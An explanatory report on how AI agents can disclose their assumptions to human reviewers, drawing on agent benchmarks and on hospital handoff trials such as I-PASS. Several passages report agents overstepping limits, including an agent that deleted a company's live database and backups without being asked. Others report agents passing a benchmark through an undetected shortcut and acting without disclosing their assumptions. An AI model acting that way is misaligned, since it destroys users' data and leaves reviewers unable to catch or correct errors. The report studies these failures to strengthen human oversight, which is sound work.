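# What AI agents should disclose about their assumptions so that human reviewers catch errors

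## Agents, assumptions and the reviewer's task

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an OECD article, adds that agents adapt to changing inputs and contexts. Most current agents pair a language model with a program called a harness. The model proposes an action, such as a search, a file edit or a database command, and the harness runs it and returns the result. The model then proposes the next action, and the cycle repeats until the task looks done. At some point a person, the reviewer, has to accept, correct or reject the work. Often the reviewer is the person who gave the instruction, and has seen none of the steps in between.

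Instructions to agents always leave things out. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) explains that people cannot list in advance everything that might matter to them, and that they often skip what seems obvious, even when an assistant could read the request in several ways. An agent that keeps working has to fill those gaps. An assumption is anything the agent treats as true without having established it, and on which its result depends. Many assumptions are right, but reviewers can correct the wrong ones only if they notice them. An assumption note, a short report in which the agent tells the reviewer what it assumed, is meant to help them do so.

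For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary lab tasks. They argue that a user who delegates a task to an agent also delegates discretion, because the agent decides which procedure to follow. The model turns the user's goal into a plan, the tools turn the plan into actions, and assumptions can enter at either step. An agent may misread the goal, or it may guess wrongly about a file or a setting while carrying out a sound plan. Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. More detailed instructions narrow this gap, but only up to a point, because a user who has to spell out every detail loses much of the benefit of delegating.

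### An invented example

The following case is invented. A manager tells an agent to "delete inactive customer accounts before Friday's billing run". The agent searches the customer database, selects 4,180 accounts and makes twelve assumptions. Eleven are right, including the assumption that "Friday" means the coming Friday. The wrong one is that "inactive" means no login for 12 months. The company has 212 customers who pay by invoice and never log in, and the agent has selected all of their accounts. The company can undo a deletion for 30 days.

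The agent makes its mistake when it turns the goal into a plan. The later steps all work correctly, and the database query returns exactly the accounts that fit the agent's definition. Spot checks do not help much. The 212 accounts make up about 5% of the list, so a reviewer who opened ten accounts at random would have roughly a 41% chance of opening at least one of them. Even then, the account would show no login for 12 months, as the agent had reported. One sentence stating the definition might help, provided it reaches somebody who knows that the invoice customers exist.

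### Finished work with a wrong assumption inside

This happened in the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The lab's method averages the speeds for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly with a heavily labelled track to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the final figures fell within the benchmark's tolerance and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went back through the agent's steps. With a less typical fly, the output file would have looked just as tidy, and outside a benchmark there would have been no reference answer to compare it with.

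*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents behave when instructions leave out information. It compared complete versions of 48 computer tasks with versions in which the goal, context or constraints were vague or missing. Five models worked in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. When the goal was missing, agents completed the task in only 13.8% of runs, against 77.0% with full instructions. When the constraints were missing, meaning the rules about what an agent may touch or needs permission for, agents still completed the task in 77.5% of runs, so the completion rate did not reveal a problem. But only 4.7% of these runs kept to the rules, against 98.7% when the instructions stated them, and none both finished the task and kept to the rules.

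It would be unfair to call all of this agent error, since nobody had told the agents the rules. But a reviewer can't tell from a completed task that the rules were broken. Clarifying questions would not have helped much. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked a question had then worked from full instructions, compliance would have risen only to 9.4%, mostly because agents seldom asked when the constraints were missing.

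Research reports go wrong in a similar way. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed the scope, technical terms and user's stated preferences from research questions, then gave the questions to three research agents. On the vaguest versions, the agents showed no sign of noticing the missing information in 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and the question set. Cit_ations stayed about as accurate as before in the two agents where the researchers could check them, so a reviewer who checked the references would have found few new problems. But the answers scored 26% to 65% lower when judged against the original question. In one case, removing only the scope from a question about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after tonsil surgery took out the surgical setting, and the answer drifted towards patients coughing up blood.

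*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the account example. It tested coding agents on 69 kinds of maintenance work, such as deleting stale branches and clearing caches, varying only the wording of the instruction. When the instruction named a unique target, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", that share fell to 8.6%, and the agent hit a wrong target in 75.1% of the runs in which it acted. Agents picked a plausible object from the surroundings and went ahead. They acted almost as often when the wording placed the job on a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it placed the job on a contained one (65.5%). The models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, are well behind the best now available, and they ran without confirmation prompts, so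 the rates are probably worse than a careful setup would give today.

Assumptions of this kind can be very small. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent, built on the older model GPT-4.1, that had to share notes with someone the user barely knew. The instruction did not mention access rights, and the agent left the setting on "Full Access".

Some wrong guesses are impossible to miss. In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*). According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the test copy of a system. Nobody had asked it to delete anything; it was trying to fix a credentials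 problem. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and the company later recovered the data. PocketOS knew about the error at once, but the 2026 taxonomy in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* has a separate category of failure for errors that nobody notices before they affect later actions or other people. The manager in the invented example could easily face an error of this kind and hear nothing until an invoice customer complains, perhaps after the 30 days have run out.

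### Confidence, reasoning and logs

An agent can hand over several other kinds of record, but they don't replace an assumption note.

An uncertainty estimate states how likely the agent's answer is to be right. The agent in the example could honestly report 99% confidence, because it is nearly certain that each of the 4,180 accounts has had no login for 12 months. But that figure applies only if the manager meant "no login for 12 months". If there is a 60% chance that the manager meant this, and any other meaning makes the list wrong, the chance of a correct list is 0.60 × 0.99, or about 59%. Complete certainty about the database would raise it only to 60%.

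A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before or between its actions, may well contain the assumption, mixed in with a lot of other text. But an agent that did not notice it was making a choice will write nothing about it. Wen and colleagues classed a run as "unaware" only when neither the reasoning nor the final answer showed any recognition that something was missing, and this was still the most common outcome.

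The trace is the full record of an agent's steps, tool calls and results. In the example, it would accurately record the filter on the last login date, but a reader would have to find that line and realise that it determines what "inactive" means. Traces are also long. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

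An assumption note states an assumption next to the claim that depends on it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of agent systems, argues for attaching assumptions to the claims and evidence they support, because partial understanding looks stronger than it is when its assumptions are implicit. In the example, the 12-month rule belongs beside the claim "4,180 inactive accounts".

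Stating an assumption does not repair the work, because a reviewer still has to read the assumption and object to it. In three of the four conditions studied by Wen and colleagues, answers lost more quality when agents named an assumption and carried on than they did in unaware runs. The researchers suspect that agents stated assumptions mainly when the question was harder to guess at, which seems plausible.

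The reviewer is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Passi and Singh note that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from the AI company Anthropic showing that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the permission prompts they see. The figure does not show how many of those approvals were mistakes, and most may have been sensible. But even sensible approvals can make a reviewer less careful. In the invented example, eleven of the twelve assumptions are right, and a reviewer who has checked several without finding an error may be reading faster by the time the definition of "inactive" comes up.

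### Handoffs between clinicians

Hospitals have a similar problem at every change of shift. In a handoff, or handover, one clinician transfers a patient's information and care to another. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, identify the start of the night shift as especially critical because the night doctor is responsible for more patients, does not know most of them, and has less supervision from senior colleagues. Handoffs are a useful comparison for agents because in both cases a busy person takes responsibility for work they did not see, based largely on a short report from whoever did it.

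Hospitals have tried to standardize what that report contains. I-PASS, which the paediatrician Amy Starmer and her team developed in 2011, has five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last, the person taking over restates the handoff in their own words. Trials have linked I-PASS, together with training, to fewer medical errors. SBAR is shorter (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), and the variant ISBAR begins with an introduction.

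Without guidance, doctors give reports that omit needed information and include much that is not needed. Huber and colleagues analysed a simulated Friday evening in Geneva, in which 30 physicians, nearly all without handoff training, passed patients on to a colleague. Three senior doctors had agreed beforehand on what each report needed to contain. On average the physicians conveyed 51.9% of it, and only 37.2% of what they conveyed was on the list. Supervisors, with about six and a half more years of experience, did no better than residents. Another panel might have drawn up a different list, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Senders also seem to be poor judges of their own reports. Huber and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Chang and colleagues in which the most important point about a patient did not get across in 60% of cases, although the sender was convinced that it had.

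The comparison is weak in other respects. A clinician who takes over a patient continues the care. They can question the sender, as all 30 of the Geneva physicians did, and examine the patient, whose condition may change in ways that expose a mistake. A reviewer judges finished or proposed work, and the 4,180 accounts will not change in ways that expose a mistake. The senders also differ, since a doctor who leaves out a fact usually knows it, whereas an agent may not have registered that it made a choice.

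Few handoff studies measure the detection rate, the share of real errors in the work that the reviewer finds. Most measure what the sender omitted, what the receiver remembered or whether patients came to harm. One of the Geneva patients, who was taking ibuprofen, had a rash that looked allergic, and none of the physicians thought to stop the drug. A study of error detection would have tested whether the colleague taking over noticed, but Huber and colleagues could not do this because one of the investigators played that colleague.

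## What structured handoffs changed in hospitals

Assumption notes take up reviewers' time, so before requiring them it helps to know whether a fixed structure makes such reports more useful. Hospitals have tried structured handoffs for more than a decade, and several research teams have counted the errors and injuries that followed. The largest before-and-after studies found fewer errors, but the randomised trials found only better handoffs, with no clear benefit for patients.

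### The nine-hospital study

The best-known result comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), by Starmer and colleagues. They introduced I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada, none of which had a standard handoff programme. At each hospital, they recorded errors for six months, spent the next six introducing the programme, and then recorded errors again during the same six months of the following year. The hospitals joined in three waves between January 2011 and May 2013. The study had no separate control group.

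The I-PASS headings were only one of the programme's seven parts. Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, also attended a two-hour workshop on teamwork and handoff technique, practised in a one-hour role-playing session and had a computer module for self-study. Senior doctors took part in a development programme and used observation forms to give residents feedback. A campaign with a logo and posters promoted the change. Each hospital built the headings into its software for written handoffs and expected both a written and a spoken handoff for every patient.

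A research nurse at each hospital checked medical records, orders and incident reports for errors five days a week, and collected reports from ward nurses and residents. Two physicians then classified each suspected incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change. The research nurses did know, which may have introduced some bias. The physicians initially agreed on only about 70% of incidents.

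Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors (preventable failures in care, whether or not they caused harm) fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, the errors that harmed patients, fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Harm from treatment that involved no error hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8 per 100). That is reassuring, because better handoffs should not prevent such harm, whereas a less thorough search by the nurses in the second period would probably have lowered this figure too.

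The extra structure added almost no time to spoken handoffs, which took 2.4 minutes per patient before the programme and 2.5 minutes after it. The researchers also checked written and spoken handoffs for 14 elements, such as a to-do list and a contingency plan, and all 14 appeared more often afterwards.

#### Which errors fell

Diagnostic errors fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions. Errors in taking a patient's history or examining them fell from 43 cases to none, a drop so complete that it may partly reflect a change in how people recorded them. But medication errors, nearly half of the total at the start, fell only from 12.0 to 11.1 per 100, a difference that chance could explain. Errors in procedures did not fall (1.5 before and 1.6 after). The largest drop, from 4.3 to 2.0, was in "other and multifactorial" errors. It accounts for about 40% of the whole improvement, and it is hard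 to say how better handoffs contributed to it.

Still, the pattern makes some sense. A doctor who takes over with a wrong idea of a patient's condition may miss a diagnosis, and a clearer handoff could correct that idea. But a doctor can write down the wrong dose even after a perfect handoff. The wrong definition of "inactive" in the invented account-deletion case is closer to a diagnostic error. An assumption note may therefore be more useful for catching mistakes like this than for catching a faulty database command, although evidence from children's wards can only suggest this.

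#### Differences between the hospitals

Error rates fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At the two with the highest initial rates, errors per 100 admissions fell from 54.0 to 29.8 and from 56.3 to 39.8. At the other seven combined, the rate fell from 17.3 to 15.1, or about 13%. A hospital with an ordinary error rate should therefore probably expect a smaller reduction than the overall 23%.

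At one hospital, errors rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100, though this too could be chance. Handoffs had improved there, as they had at all nine hospitals. Starmer and colleagues could not explain why better handoffs did not reduce errors everywhere, but they suggest uneven implementation, differences in how hospitals detected errors, and too few patients at some sites to show an effect.

### Other before-and-after results

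The nine-hospital study followed a trial run at a single children's hospital, which used SIGNOUT?, an older set of headings. *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025) reports that errors there fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions. The hospital had also moved handoffs to a quiet, private room and merged separate handoffs into one for the whole team, and either change might have prevented errors without any headings.

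*I-PASS handover system*, a 2021 editorial by Shahian, describes a later rollout of I-PASS across several specialties at 16 hospitals in 2015 and 2016. Staff reported 27% fewer adverse events, which suggests that I-PASS can work outside paediatrics. This is weaker evidence than the 2014 figures because staff were reporting on their own hospitals.

In all these studies, something other than the handoff programme could have lowered the error rate during the same 18 months, such as a new records system, a change in staffing or another safety campaign. Starmer and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that their design could not prove cause and effect. They thought the programme was the most likely explanation because handoffs and errors improved together at most of the hospitals, while harm not caused by errors stayed level. That argument is reasonable, but it comes from the people who developed I-PASS.

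### The randomised trials

Two randomised trials tested versions of I-PASS in intensive care. Both used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit starts with its old routine and the units switch to the new one on different dates, in random order. At most points in the trial, researchers can compare units that have switched with units that have not, which helps them separate the programme's effect from changes that affect every unit over time.

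Parent, LaGrone and Albirair (2018), in *Effect of standardized handoff curriculum on improved clinician preparedness*, tested a version of the structured handoff called UW-IPASS in eight intensive care units. The trial covered 1,488 handoffs from October 2015 to May 2016, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Standardized handoff improves ICU provider preparedness, reduces early morning order entry*. The main result, according to Shahian, was that clinicians felt unprepared for their shift because of a poor handoff after 35 of 343 handoffs (10.2%) under the old routine and 53 of 740 (7.2%) under the new one.

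The size of this effect is very uncertain. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 0.68, meaning the odds of feeling unprepared were about a third lower with UW-IPASS. The trial's own estimate is 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74), presumably lower because its statistical model adjusts for time and for differences between units. Patients spent no less time in intensive care or on a ventilator, and they needed a breathing tube put back no less often. Clinicians who feel prepared may also have missed something, just as a reviewer can feel well informed by a note that leaves out an important assumption.

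#### The Argentine trial

*Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events* (Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in six children's intensive care units in Argentina. The trial used a Spanish version of the full I-PASS programme, including the workshop, simulations, observation and posters. The programme raised the share of written handoffs that stated how ill the patient was from 0.7% to 94.5%, and the share of spoken handoffs that included synthesis by receiver from 1.3% to 87.6%.

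Reviewers then searched 1,465 medical records for signs of harm. They found 60.4 preventable adverse events per 1,000 days in hospital under both the old routine and the new one (rate ratio 1.0, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.34). Staff did not think communication had improved, either. Handoffs took 7.29 minutes per patient instead of 5.96, though the whole session took about as long as before.

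This trial is the most direct challenge to the 2014 result, because the programme was nearly the same and the doctors clearly followed it. The interval narrowly excludes a fall as large as the 30% that Starmer and colleagues reported, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in preventable adverse events from 12% to 4.5%, which is more than anyone should expect from better handoffs alone.

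#### The Vancouver trial

Tam, Nijjar and colleagues (2018), in *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*, studied a hospital where one senior resident covered more than 100 patients overnight, so the daytime teams could hand over only some of them. The researchers randomly assigned nine ward teams to a new routine and nine to their usual one. The new routine included a 45-minute training session, a list of which patients to hand over, a pocket card with the SIGNOUT? headings, and a fixed time and quiet place to meet.

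Teams with the new routine handed over 62.9 patients per 1,000 patient-nights, compared with 46.9 for the others. Their patients were also more likely to receive tests or treatment overnight (26.4 compared with 17.6 per 1,000). Tam and colleagues think this is because handoffs often include specific requests, such as a blood transfusion if a result falls below a certain level. But the new routine had no clear benefit for patients. Errors affected 12 of 250 patients handed over under the new routine (4.8%) and 8 of 196 under the old one (4.1%). Death rates and transfers to intensive care were also similar.

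With only 20 errors in total, the trial could not have detected a realistic improvement. A trial would need roughly 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 23% reduction from a rate of 4.1%, and more than that because patients on the same team tend to have similar results. The two groups also may not have been equally ill, because the researchers looked for errors only among patients whom the teams had handed over, and the new routine changed which patients those were.

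A prominent warning in a handoff leads people to act. Some of the extra tests may have helped patients in ways the trial did not measure, but they may also have been unnecessary. An assumption note could similarly lead a reviewer to spend an hour checking eleven correct assumptions because the note lists them.

#### Why the trials might have missed a benefit

Shahian argues that the trials should not deter hospitals from using structured handoffs. Handoffs are only one influence on patient outcomes, and intensive care units are already so careful that other checks may catch what a poor handoff leaves out. Staff who know that a trial is coming may also improve their handoffs early, which makes the old and new routines look more alike. Measures such as length of stay depend on so many factors that a modest drop in errors could easily go undetected.

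These are good reasons not to conclude that I-PASS fails. But Shahian's claim that the evidence for it is overwhelming seems too strong. The claim rests partly on personal experience and partly on the view that randomised trials are a poor way to study social change in hospitals. If the trials were too small or too insensitive to detect a benefit, the size of the benefit is still unknown, and the before-and-after studies still have the weaknesses that made people want trials.

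### More information in the handoff

The evidence on what clinicians tell each other is much more consistent. *A partially structured postoperative handoff protocol improves communication* reports the HATRICC study, which Meghan Lane-Fall, Scott Halpern and colleagues ran in two surgical intensive care units between 2014 and 2016. The protocol required clinicians to meet at the bedside when a patient arrived from the operating room and work through an information template. Trained observers counted how many of 13 possible topics each handoff left out, and the researchers concluded that the protocol improved communication.

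In a randomised trial in Hamburg, Cornelie Salzwedel and colleagues compared 121 handovers from the operating room to intensive care, some with a checklist of 13 categories and some without. The checklist increased the quantity and quality of the information passed on, according to *Handover checklists improve quantity quality of information*, a trade press report. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) analysed 705 electronic handoffs in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* and found that eight of nine elements were still clearly better after 18 months. Rates of readmission and several complications did not differ significantly.

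So a team that requires a structured note can reasonably expect to get more of the information it asks for, though reviewers may not use it to catch mistakes. Counting omissions also misses anything that isn't on the observer's list. In the invented example, an observer who checked the note for the date range, the number of accounts and the time of the billing run might find nothing missing, even if the note never defined "inactive".

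### How the 2025 review grades the evidence

McCarthy and colleagues searched for studies of 12 handoff tools published between January 2013 and mid-2024. They included only handoffs within a hospital unit, such as those at a change of shift, and excluded studies that measured only the clarity of communication. They found 13 original studies and two earlier reviews. Only SBAR and I-PASS had enough evidence to judge, and McCarthy and colleagues concluded that both probably improve patient safety.

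The reviewers used a version of GRADE, a standard system for rating how much confidence a body of evidence deserves. They rated the evidence that I-PASS reduces errors and adverse events as moderate, and the evidence for SBAR as low. The I-PASS rating started at low because most of the studies compared results before and after the programme was introduced. The reviewers raised it partly because there are good theoretical reasons to expect a benefit, similar methods have helped in fields such as air travel, and researchers had carefully described the programme and its setting.

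The raised rating is defensible, but it depends on a judgement about theory as well as on patient results. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence of clinical benefit from I-PASS comes almost entirely from its developers and covers only physicians, and that neither of its two randomised trials found a significant effect on patient outcomes. Another review, *Physician inpatient handoffs* (2025), calls the literature mixed and notes that there are few randomised trials. Newer work has not always strengthened the evidence. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* (Osman Ahmed, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) again compared handoffs before and after training, and measured how closely doctors followed the headings.

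SBAR's rating is weaker partly because it is hard to get people to use a format properly. McCarthy and colleagues cite a review by Lo and colleagues in which large improvements in following SBAR appeared only in classrooms, while improvements on working wards were small to moderate.

### Crediting one part of a bundle

Suppose that I-PASS did cause the whole improvement at the nine hospitals. It would still be unclear how much of it to credit to the headings. Say that the headings alone prevent *a* errors per 100 admissions and the rest of the programme alone prevents *b*. The two together may prevent a further *c*, because trained doctors make better use of the headings. The study estimates only the sum:

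*a* + *b* + *c* = 24.5 − 18.8 = 5.7

All 5.7 might be due to the headings, or to the workshop and feedback, or neither part might have any effect without the other. The error counts fit each of these explanations equally well.

Randomising the whole bundle does not solve this problem. The Argentine trial and UW-IPASS could provide stronger evidence about whether a programme worked, but not about which part was responsible. To separate the parts, researchers would need some units with only the headings, some with only the training, some with both and some with neither. None of the I-PASS studies used this design. Starmer and colleagues said that bundling prevented them from finding out which elements were most essential.

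*Systematic review and meta analysis of interventions* found that bundles are also common for handoffs from the operating room to intensive care. Some people who run these programmes doubt that the headings account for most of the improvement. In *Implementation of a standardized handoff system (I-PASS)*, a Brazilian team reports that doctors passed on more and better information without taking longer. Because doctors also spent less time on interruptions and unrelated topics, the team suspects that its discussions of teamwork and preventable errors contributed.

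A German trial comes closest to testing a template without the training. Physicians on seven intensive care wards received an iPad checklist based on SBAR and only brief instructions. In the comparison periods, they used the same device with a checklist about matters such as insurance and vaccination. Across 1,038 admissions, death rates, length of stay and readmissions did not differ significantly. Organ-failure scores in the first 24 hours did differ, but McCarthy and colleagues describe the scores with the SBAR checklist as worse, while AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, the government report behind their review, describes them as better. It seems best to give that result no weight. The trial gives no support to the idea that a good template is enough, but templates could still help, since deaths and length of stay are blunt measures of a handoff.

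### Copying the template into agent software

The hospitals that reduced errors by 23% did much more than introduce five headings, so their result doesn't show that adding headings alone to an agent's final report would work as well. Some of the extra work may be unnecessary for software, because much of it went into persuading busy doctors to use the format. An agent can usually follow the headings from its first run, without a workshop or a poster.

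But residents both give and receive handoffs, so the people listening to an I-PASS handoff had also been trained. They had learned what each part was for and had practised responding to it. Adding headings to an agent's report doesn't give reviewers that training. The manager in the invented example might see "Assumptions" above a list of twelve items and not realise that this is the part to challenge.

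Senior doctors at the hospitals also observed residents' handoffs and told them what was wrong. An equivalent for agents would be a person who regularly compares a sample of notes with the traces and changes the agent's instructions when the notes leave things out. Without this, a team would know only that the agent had filled in every heading. The Argentine doctors filled in nearly all of theirs, but the rate of preventable harm did not change.

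A more basic difference is that a doctor who sees "contingency plans" on a form usually knows something about the patient that belongs there, and the form is a reminder to mention it. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, agents often didn't notice gaps in their instructions, and a heading can't remind an agent of a gap it never noticed. A heading might prompt an agent to go back and look for its assumptions, but it might equally produce a list of harmless ones. The hospital studies don't show which is more likely.

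A structured note is still worth requiring for work that a reviewer has to approve. It takes an agent little effort to write, and the hospital evidence gives good reason to think that a fixed structure brings out information that would otherwise be missed. The evidence that it reduces errors is weaker and comes from programmes that changed what both sides of the handoff did. For now, a team that adopts only the headings should keep its existing checks. In the account example, that means keeping the 30-day recovery period and asking somebody in billing to look at the list before the agent deletes anything.

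## Choosing which assumptions to disclose

An agent filling in a section headed "Assumptions" has to decide what belongs there. If it lists everything, it will bury the one doubtful assumption among harmless ones, but if it lists only what seems important, it may leave out the one that is wrong. Many assumptions never need to reach the reviewer, because the agent can check some itself and should ask about a few before it acts. The rest are candidates for the note to the reviewer, and the agent can rank them by how much a correction would save.

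### When an agent may act on an assumption

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes a standard for when an agent may go ahead. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". The request takes for granted that exactly one reservation fits that name, which linguists call a presupposition. Listeners normally accept a presupposition unless somebody objects. The paper argues that a search result can serve as the objection, for example by showing two reservations.

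They call an action licensed if every claim behind it meets at least one of these conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

- Settled: what the agent has observed shows that the claim is true.
- Resolved: the agent asked the user about the claim, and the user decided it in favour of the action or authorised the action anyway.
- Disclosed: the agent told the user about the claim while the user could still undo the action.

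In symbols, Π(*u*) is the set of claims behind the instruction *u*, and σ is the set of all situations that fit what the agent has observed. Each claim φ is also a set, containing the situations in which it is true. An action *a* is licensed if and only if, for every φ in Π(*u*):

σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ *Q*ₐ ∩ *V*ₐ, or φ ∈ *D*ₐ

The expression σ ⊆ φ means the claim is true in every situation consistent with the agent's observations. *Q*ₐ contains the claims the agent put to the user, *V*ₐ those the user decided or authorised, and *D*ₐ those the agent disclosed in time.

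The standard has a parallel in agency law. According to a 1958 American summary quoted by Zhao and colleagues, a human agent who should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

In the hypothetical account-deletion case, deleted accounts can be recovered for 30 days. A note could justify the deletion if it reached the manager on day 2, while recovery was still possible, but on day 31 even a clear note would come too late.

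### What agents do when two records match

Zhao and colleagues built 16 task templates in 14 fields of work. In each, the user asks for one irreversible action on a named record, and the agent has tools to search for records, open them and carry out the action. The researchers varied how many records matched the name and how much of this the search revealed. They first tested 36 earlier agents, then tested three of the newest models available in October 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra) on selected versions, running each version 80 times per agent. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent went ahead with the action.

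| Records that fit | What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |
| Two | One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | One record, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| Two | One record and no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |

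The earlier agents acted far more often when they saw only a count of the matching reservations than when they saw a full list, even though both showed that two reservations fit the name. Most of the agents could report the number correctly when the researchers asked for it separately, so they often had the information but failed to use it. Runs rarely ended in a cancellation when the agent opened the second record, while about three quarters of the other runs did. The agents decided for themselves whether to open it, so this comparison doesn't prove that opening it prevented cancellations.

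The newest models opened the second record every time they saw a count, and never acted. But when nothing pointed to another record, they acted almost as often as they did with a single match. More careful reasoning would not have helped them, as Zhao and colleagues show with a short proof. Suppose that every lookup available to the agent returns the same results whether one record exists or two. The agent chooses each step from what it has seen so far, so it takes the same steps with the same probabilities in both situations. If α is the probability that it acts before asking a question, then

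α(one record) = α(two records)

If the lookups differ slightly, so that the probability of any set of possible transcripts differs by at most ε between the two situations, then the two values of α also differ by at most ε.

The agent in the account example is in this position if it can read only the login table, where 212 customers who pay by invoice look the same as 212 customers who left. Telling the agent to be careful might make it hesitate more, but it would hesitate just as much in a company with no invoice customers.

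Zhao and colleagues tested such an instruction, a single line telling agents to ask for clarification if several records fit or if a record contradicts the user. It cut the earlier agents' rate of acting on a bare count from 54% to 9%. But with that line, 16 of the 36 agents acted in at most a quarter of runs even when only one record fitted. Only seven agents still acted when one record fitted and mostly stopped when two did.

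### Sorting the assumptions

An agent can apply the standard by sorting its assumptions before it acts, but it first has to find them. Checking each part of the planned command is probably more reliable than asking the agent what it assumed, because when an agent fills a gap without noticing, the value it chose often appears in the command, like the 12 months in the example's date filter. This check will miss some assumptions. In the example, the agent's mistake was to leave invoice customers in, so nothing in the command mentions them.

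Writing out each assumption as a plain statement may also help. In another set of tasks by Zhao and colleagues, users asked for an action on a record, such as a folder, that they assumed was empty, but the search result showed one item attached. Among the 27 agents that reliably acted when the record really was empty, the rate of going ahead was 67% when the user left the assumption unspoken and 28% when the user stated it ("It is empty"). However, adding "there is only one" to the reservation tasks raised the rate from 65% to 78% among 18 agents. The agents seem to have checked claims about the record they were about to change and trusted claims about other records. The user made the statement in both cases, so agents might treat their own statements differently.

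The agent can then take each assumption through these steps:

1. Check it, if a lookup that changes nothing could show whether it is true.
2. Ask about it before acting, if no lookup can settle it and the user could not reverse a mistake in time.
3. Disclose it, if it is still open but the user can reverse the action. If a mistake would be expensive and an answer is easy to get, asking is still better.
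4. Leave it out of the note, if the agent has confirmed it or if a mistake would cost less than the time needed to read about it.

An assumption that fails a check goes no further. The agent changes its plan, or asks the user what to do.

#### What the agent can check

The agent can confirm six of the twelve assumptions in the account example just by looking them up: that it is connected to the live database, that the search returned every matching account, that the login field includes the mobile app, that the list contains no staff accounts, that the company can restore all of the accounts for 30 days, and that the next billing run is on the coming Friday. Once the agent has confirmed these, it can leave them out of the note.

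The other six stay open, including the definition of "inactive", which the agent can't test against payment records because they are in a separate billing system it can't read. If it could, it would find that 212 supposedly inactive customers had recently paid. That wouldn't settle what the manager meant, but it would give the agent a strong reason to ask.

A check's reliability depends on the tool used to run it. Zhao and colleagues examined a hand-picked sample of 418 lookup tools. Among the tools from general-purpose servers and toolkits, about two in five of those that limit how many results they return give no sign that more exist. An agent using such a tool could report in good faith that it had found every inactive account when it had missed some.

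Better tools can make some assumptions unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to 87 tasks in a standard test of retail service agents. When the lookup returned that customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. When the lookup was changed to require the customer's street before returning any account, the earlier agents made no wrong changes. They completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one such customer. This is a better result than having the agents disclose that they assumed they had the right account. However, the simulated customer always knew the street and gave it truthfully, so a real service would also need identity checks.

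#### What the agent should ask

A question helps only if the possible answers would lead to different actions. In the retail test, the two newest models changed the wrong account 14 times after raising a doubt about it. Ten of those changes followed an answer that could not distinguish the two customers, and none followed an answer that could.

The manager would probably answer "yes" to "Shall I delete the inactive accounts?" even if the list were wrong. "Do any of your customers buy from you without logging in?" is a better question, because a "yes" would change the list. But an agent is unlikely to think of that question if it doesn't know such customers might exist. It could at least give the manager its definition of "inactive" and ask which customers that definition would wrongly include.

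#### What the agent may disclose afterwards

Agents may act more freely when they know an action can be reversed, yet still not report what they assumed. Zhao and colleagues repeated some of the tasks with 13 earlier agents, telling them that the action was reversible and giving them a tool to restore the record. Several agents that had held back became more willing to act. Of the 12 agents that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 told the user about the other record in at most half of those runs.

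The scoring was generous, since a final message counted as disclosure if it contained a word such as "two" or "another". The test did not include the newest models, which may do better. But a team should not assume that an undo button will make an agent disclose more, and may need to require disclosure explicitly.

Some agents also disclosed the problem too late. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, mentioned the other reservation in 63% of the runs in which it had carried out an irreversible action, but by then the user could do nothing about it.

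#### What the agent can leave out

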